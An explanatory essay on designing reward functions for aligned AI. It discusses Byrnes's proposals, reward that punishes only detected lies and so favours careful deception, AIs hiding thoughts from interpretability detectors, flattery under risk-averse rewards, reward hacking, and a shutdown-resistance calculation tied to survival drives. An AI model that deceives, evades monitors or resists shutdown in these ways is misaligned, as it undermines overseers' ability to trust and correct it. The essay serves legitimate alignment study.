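Whether a robot acts morally depends mostly on that link between its reward and other people's needs. Under the homeostatic reward described earlier, the robot gains only by meeting its own needs. Suppose we add the relief of another person's needs, multiplied by a weight $w$. If helping increases the robot's needs by 3 units and reduces the person's by 5, the robot gains by helping only when $5w$ is more than 3, so $w$ must be above 0.6. Making the robot more fragile does not raise $w$. The designer still has to choose the weight and find a way to measure the other person's needs.

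### Protective instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Hinton didn't have a technical method for giving AI such instincts.

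Parental care is an encouraging example because parents often make great sacrifices to protect their children, without needing the children to supervise them. However, selection favoured parental care because children carry their parents' genes, and training an AI gives it no comparable connection to us. Care also differs from obedience. A good parent responds to a crying baby but also decides where the baby lives and takes dangerous things away from it. An AI with strong parental feelings might protect people while leaving them few decisions of their own.

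### How genes could specify a social desire

Hinton's suggestion and LeCun's reward for seeing joy both require attaching reward to something that a mind must first learn to recognise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the corresponding puzzle in biology in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It is fairly easy to imagine genes that make a smell rewarding, because a smell begins with a chemical signal, but much harder to imagine genes that make someone want a good reputation, because the brain has to learn a great deal before it can represent a reputation.

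Sutskever considered whether genes attach reward to a fixed place in the brain where such knowledge usually ends up. He rejected this idea because children who lose half of their brain can develop the usual regions in the remaining half, but he had no other answer.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to illustrate his proposal for how a thought could come to trigger an innate reaction. Genes can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is somewhere in the room. If the detector were the only source of fear, closing your eyes would make you feel better. Byrnes suggests that the brain also learns to predict when the detector will fire, and that this prediction can set off the same reaction, so the thought of an unseen spider becomes unpleasant.

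Byrnes thinks compassion works in a similar way. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and a learned predictor extends the reaction to people we only think about. This would explain why news of a distant friend's illness can hurt. It is still a hypothesis, and he says it needs much more evidence, especially from maps of the connections between brain cells.

### A call for reward function design

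In December 2025 Byrnes argued in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that too few people work on how to design reward functions. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers draw on, which concentrates on the brain areas that learn from reward and neglects the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks most of the reward function is.

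Small changes to a reward function can have large effects. The program AlphaZero learned to play board games by playing against itself. If its designers had given it +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same learning method would have made it extremely good at losing.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that learns mostly from reward, as he thinks people do. With the wrong reward function, he expects such an AI to be indifferent to whether people live or die and to act kindly only when kindness benefits it. He gives the example of someone without social drives who watches a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they like ice cream. Most people also feel some urge to copy others, particularly people they admire. Byrnes thinks this urge comes from our innate rewards, so an AI without a similar reward wouldn't have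 it.

He does not think language models are like this by default, because they take much of their behaviour from human writing. But he expects this protection to weaken as more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues found an increase in reward-seeking in o3, which is consistent with that.

Byrnes contrasted a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took experts 15 years and billions of dollars. One reader replied that evolution and childhood prepare the human driver, and that people have spent a century designing roads to suit human abilities. Reward functions may therefore explain little of the difference. Another reader thought the field should also cover language models, whose rewards often come from one model grading another by written principles. This reader knew of little work comparing what different rewards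 of this kind produce.

Byrnes does not claim to know what the right reward function is, or even that one exists. He thinks a proof that none exists would also be useful.

### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

He thinks the problem is hard. For example, a designer who wants to punish an AI for lying can punish only the lies that someone detects, so in practice the designer punishes it for getting caught.

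Suppose every lie earns 1 point, whether or not anyone catches it, and getting caught costs 10. If $q$ is the chance of getting caught, the average reward for a lie is

$$1 - 10q$$

Suppose an AI earns 1 point for a lie and loses 10 if people catch it. A clumsy lie that people catch half the time then earns −4 on average, while a careful lie that they catch 2% of the time earns 0.8. Training therefore discourages clumsy lies and encourages careful ones. Raising the penalty to 100 would discourage this careful lie too, but the AI would still gain on average from any lie that people catch less than 1% of the time.

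Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the AI visibly does or what happens in the world. He argues that all such rewards will eventually lead a capable AI to pretend to cooperate while it looks for chances to do otherwise. The example supports only a narrower claim, that training will favour any kind of dishonesty that increases the reward and goes undetected. An AI might still learn a general habit of honesty if it does so before it discovers careful lies.

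### Rewards that read thoughts

Human compassion seems to work differently. Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being will buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out. Just thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad, and that feeling acts as a punishment even if nobody catches him.

An artificial version would need a reward that depends partly on what the AI is thinking, but this alone would not make the AI kind. A curiosity bonus also depends on the agent's internal state, because it measures the agent's surprise, but Byrnes thinks curiosity makes the safety problem worse.

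Yudkowsky makes a well-known objection to using a detector of bad thoughts in training: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). Suppose an AI could think about deceiving people in 100 different ways, and a detector recognises 90 of them. If training punishes whatever the detector finds, those 90 may disappear while the other 10 remain. Safety auditors who use the same detector will then find nothing, although the AI can still plan to deceive them.

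Byrnes accepts that the danger is real but defends the approach under certain conditions, because he believes human social instincts do something similar. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, defends studying the approach in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He thinks critics fear that companies will adopt it and ruin their own safety tools, but he considers quick adoption less likely than they do because companies would have to change carefully optimised training systems.

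The human case is only partly reassuring. People use the same understanding of others' feelings to cooperate, compete and predict what others will do, so losing it would make all three harder. But an AI might hide its thoughts from a detector without losing any useful ability.

### Shaping desires too closely or too loosely

A designer also has to decide how long the reward should keep changing what the AI wants. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes the dangers of stopping too early and of stopping too late.

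If learning continues indefinitely, the AI's desires come to match the reward more and more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. An AI that starts out wanting to help may learn that it only needs to look helpful. The obvious remedy is to stop updating its desires at some point while it continues to learn facts. The AI might also try to keep its own desires from changing, as a person avoids cigarettes so they don't start wanting them. Whether this is good depends on what the AI already wants.

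Fixing an AI's desires early has its own problems, because the AI keeps whatever desires it has at that moment, and these may depend on accidents of training. Byrnes worries more that the ideas those desires refer to may stop fitting new situations. Suppose designers give an AI a strong desire for "human flourishing" and then fix it in place. As the AI keeps learning and invents new technology, it meets situations in which the usual signs of flourishing no longer occur together. A person would consult their own feelings about each new case, but the AI has only its old idea of flourishing to go by.

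One reader thought this underestimated current AI, pointing out that Claude already reasons in detail about unusual moral questions, using what it learned from human writing and later training. The reader also doubted that innate instincts explain most of human morality. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer without objecting to slavery, and it took argument and cultural change to alter this. If the reader is right, copying human drives would reproduce only part of what makes people behave well.

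Byrnes later wrote in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that he had exaggerated the connection between stopping updates and being kind. Stopping updates by itself produces things like phobias. The important point in the story of the aliens is that the reward depends on the belief that others are happy or suffering.

### Sympathy, approval and a rival proposal

The same 2026 essay considers what would happen if designers gave AI two human-like rewards. Sympathy reward is positive when the AI thinks someone is happy and negative when it thinks they are suffering. Approval reward depends on how the AI thinks others regard it.

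Sympathy alone could be disastrous, because a powerful AI might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that a drive for approval would counteract this, because in people it develops into pride in being honest and in respecting what others want. But an AI that wants approval could get it through flattery or, if powerful enough, by altering people's brains. He also worries that an AI might feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or feel none for people.

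His preferred version is meant to make the AI take pride in finding and sharing the truth, starting from a built-in dislike of confusion. He compares this to his own temperament. He expects the plan to fail, but currently favours it because every alternative he can think of seems worse.

In the comments, a reader suggested avoiding human-like drives altogether. The suggestion draws on *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, and gives the AI a strong dislike of risk, whatever else it wants. The value it places on having $w$ dollars would be

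$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a certain payment of \$500 is worth about 0.993. Unlimited wealth is worth 1. If a failed attempt to take over leaves the AI with nothing, it will prefer the \$500 unless its chance of success is above 99.3%. Raising that threshold to 99.9% takes a payment of only about \$690.

Giving an AI a dislike of risk is appealing because designers would not need to know its other aims. Byrnes replied that this doesn't make the AI's advice honest. For example, a company might ask an AI for a plan to stop a rival's dangerous AI, and pay it for plans that sound good. A flattering plan is certain to earn \$500, while an honest one might be rejected, so the dislike of risk favours flattery. The reader suggested delaying payment until the results were known. Byrnes answered that if the advice failed in this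 case, there might be nobody left to withhold the money.

### A drive to survive

An AI may have a reason to protect itself even without a survival drive, because staying on can help it finish a task. Designers who copy animal drives therefore need to decide separately whether to include survival. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that this reason applies to almost any goal, using the example of a chess robot that can't win any more games once someone unplugs it.

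Omohundro's argument applies to systems that plan towards future outcomes and can affect whether they stay on. Turner doubts that reward training reliably produces such systems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that he wasted thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking because he assumed that trained agents maximise reward. His criticism does not refute Omohundro's reasoning about AIs that plan towards long-term goals, but it makes it less certain that training will produce them.

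Byrnes thinks such an AI could also care about how it reaches its goal. It might reject any plan in which people lose control along the way. An AI that only wanted people to be in control at the end could take over now and hand back power later.

An added survival drive would change when an AI has reason to resist. Let $p_{\text{on}}$ be the chance that its goal will be achieved if it stays on, and $p_{\text{off}}$ the chance if it is shut down. Let $d$ be the value it places on survival itself, and $c$ the expected cost of resisting. If achieving the goal is worth 1, the AI gains by resisting when

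$$p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}} + d > c$$

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of finishing a job, and its replacement has a 95% chance. Without a survival drive, the left side is −0.15, so the AI does better by stepping aside. With $d = 0.3$, the left side is 0.15, and the AI gains by resisting unless resisting lowers its reward by more than that. Once the job is done, staying on no longer helps with the goal, but $d$ still rewards the AI for staying on.

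Designers can reduce the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro describes by providing a capable replacement or by giving the AI short tasks. Neither measure removes a drive to survive for its own sake. Designers who followed Man and Damasio's proposal could build in this drive deliberately. It could also arise by accident in a simulation where births and deaths determine which rewards spread, because such a simulation favours any reward that keeps agents alive long enough to reproduce.

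A robot may still need to avoid falling down stairs and running out of battery. Its designers can penalise both without penalising an orderly shutdown, which gives them most of the practical benefit of a survival drive with less of the danger.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A survival drive would conflict directly with the shutdown requirement. The failure requirement helps with Omohundro's problem, since a model that accepts an unfinished task has less reason to keep itself running. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from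 2027.

### The case for rewards that people can read

The strongest case for writing rewards by hand is that people can inspect them before any agent learns from them. If a line of code gives a point for each step that a fitness tracker records, a reader can work out that shaking the tracker will earn points. If a neural network computes the reward instead, nobody can read its millions of connections this way. Testers can try the network on examples, but they will find only the faults those examples reveal.

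Byrnes argues that when an agent closely follows its reward, researchers can examine the reward function and ask which strategies it would favour. They will not foresee every strategy, just as a person who knows the rules of chess cannot predict the next move of the chess program Stockfish. But the reward function gives them something definite to examine, which they lack when an agent's desires depend on accidents of training.

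A hand-written reward is also easier to correct. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire. A designer can see which points encouraged this and replace them with rewards for following the course. Fixing an evolved reward function may require running the search again, and the new function may differ in other ways.

But people can read some reward functions found by search. Eureka's were short programs, and Metoyer's had only twelve numbers, so it was possible to calculate afterwards why the reset was attractive. A designer could allow only reward functions that people can read, and have someone check the one the search selects before using it.

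People can read a reward function and still miss its flaws. For example, they may approve a penalty for lying without noticing that it punishes only detected lies. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that future reward functions will consist of code rather than ordinary language, so designers cannot just write "support human well-being". Developers of language models come closer to this when they write principles in English and have another model grade answers by them. But people cannot tell from the principles how the grader will apply them to an unusual case. Moreover, people can correct mistakes in a reward function only as long as the AI lets them.

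Researchers could design a reward function's general form by hand and use a search to tune it. A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested simulating groups of agents and searching for rewards that lead them to cooperate. Byrnes answered that researchers first need a better theory to find a family of reward functions that includes at least some safe ones. A search could then help set the strength of each drive, which he thinks would be very hard to guess in advance. People differ in how strong their innate drives are, and he believes that almost any drive causes serious trouble at either extreme. The simulated world would still differ from the real one, and an AI raised among other AIs might learn to feel compassion for them but not for humans.
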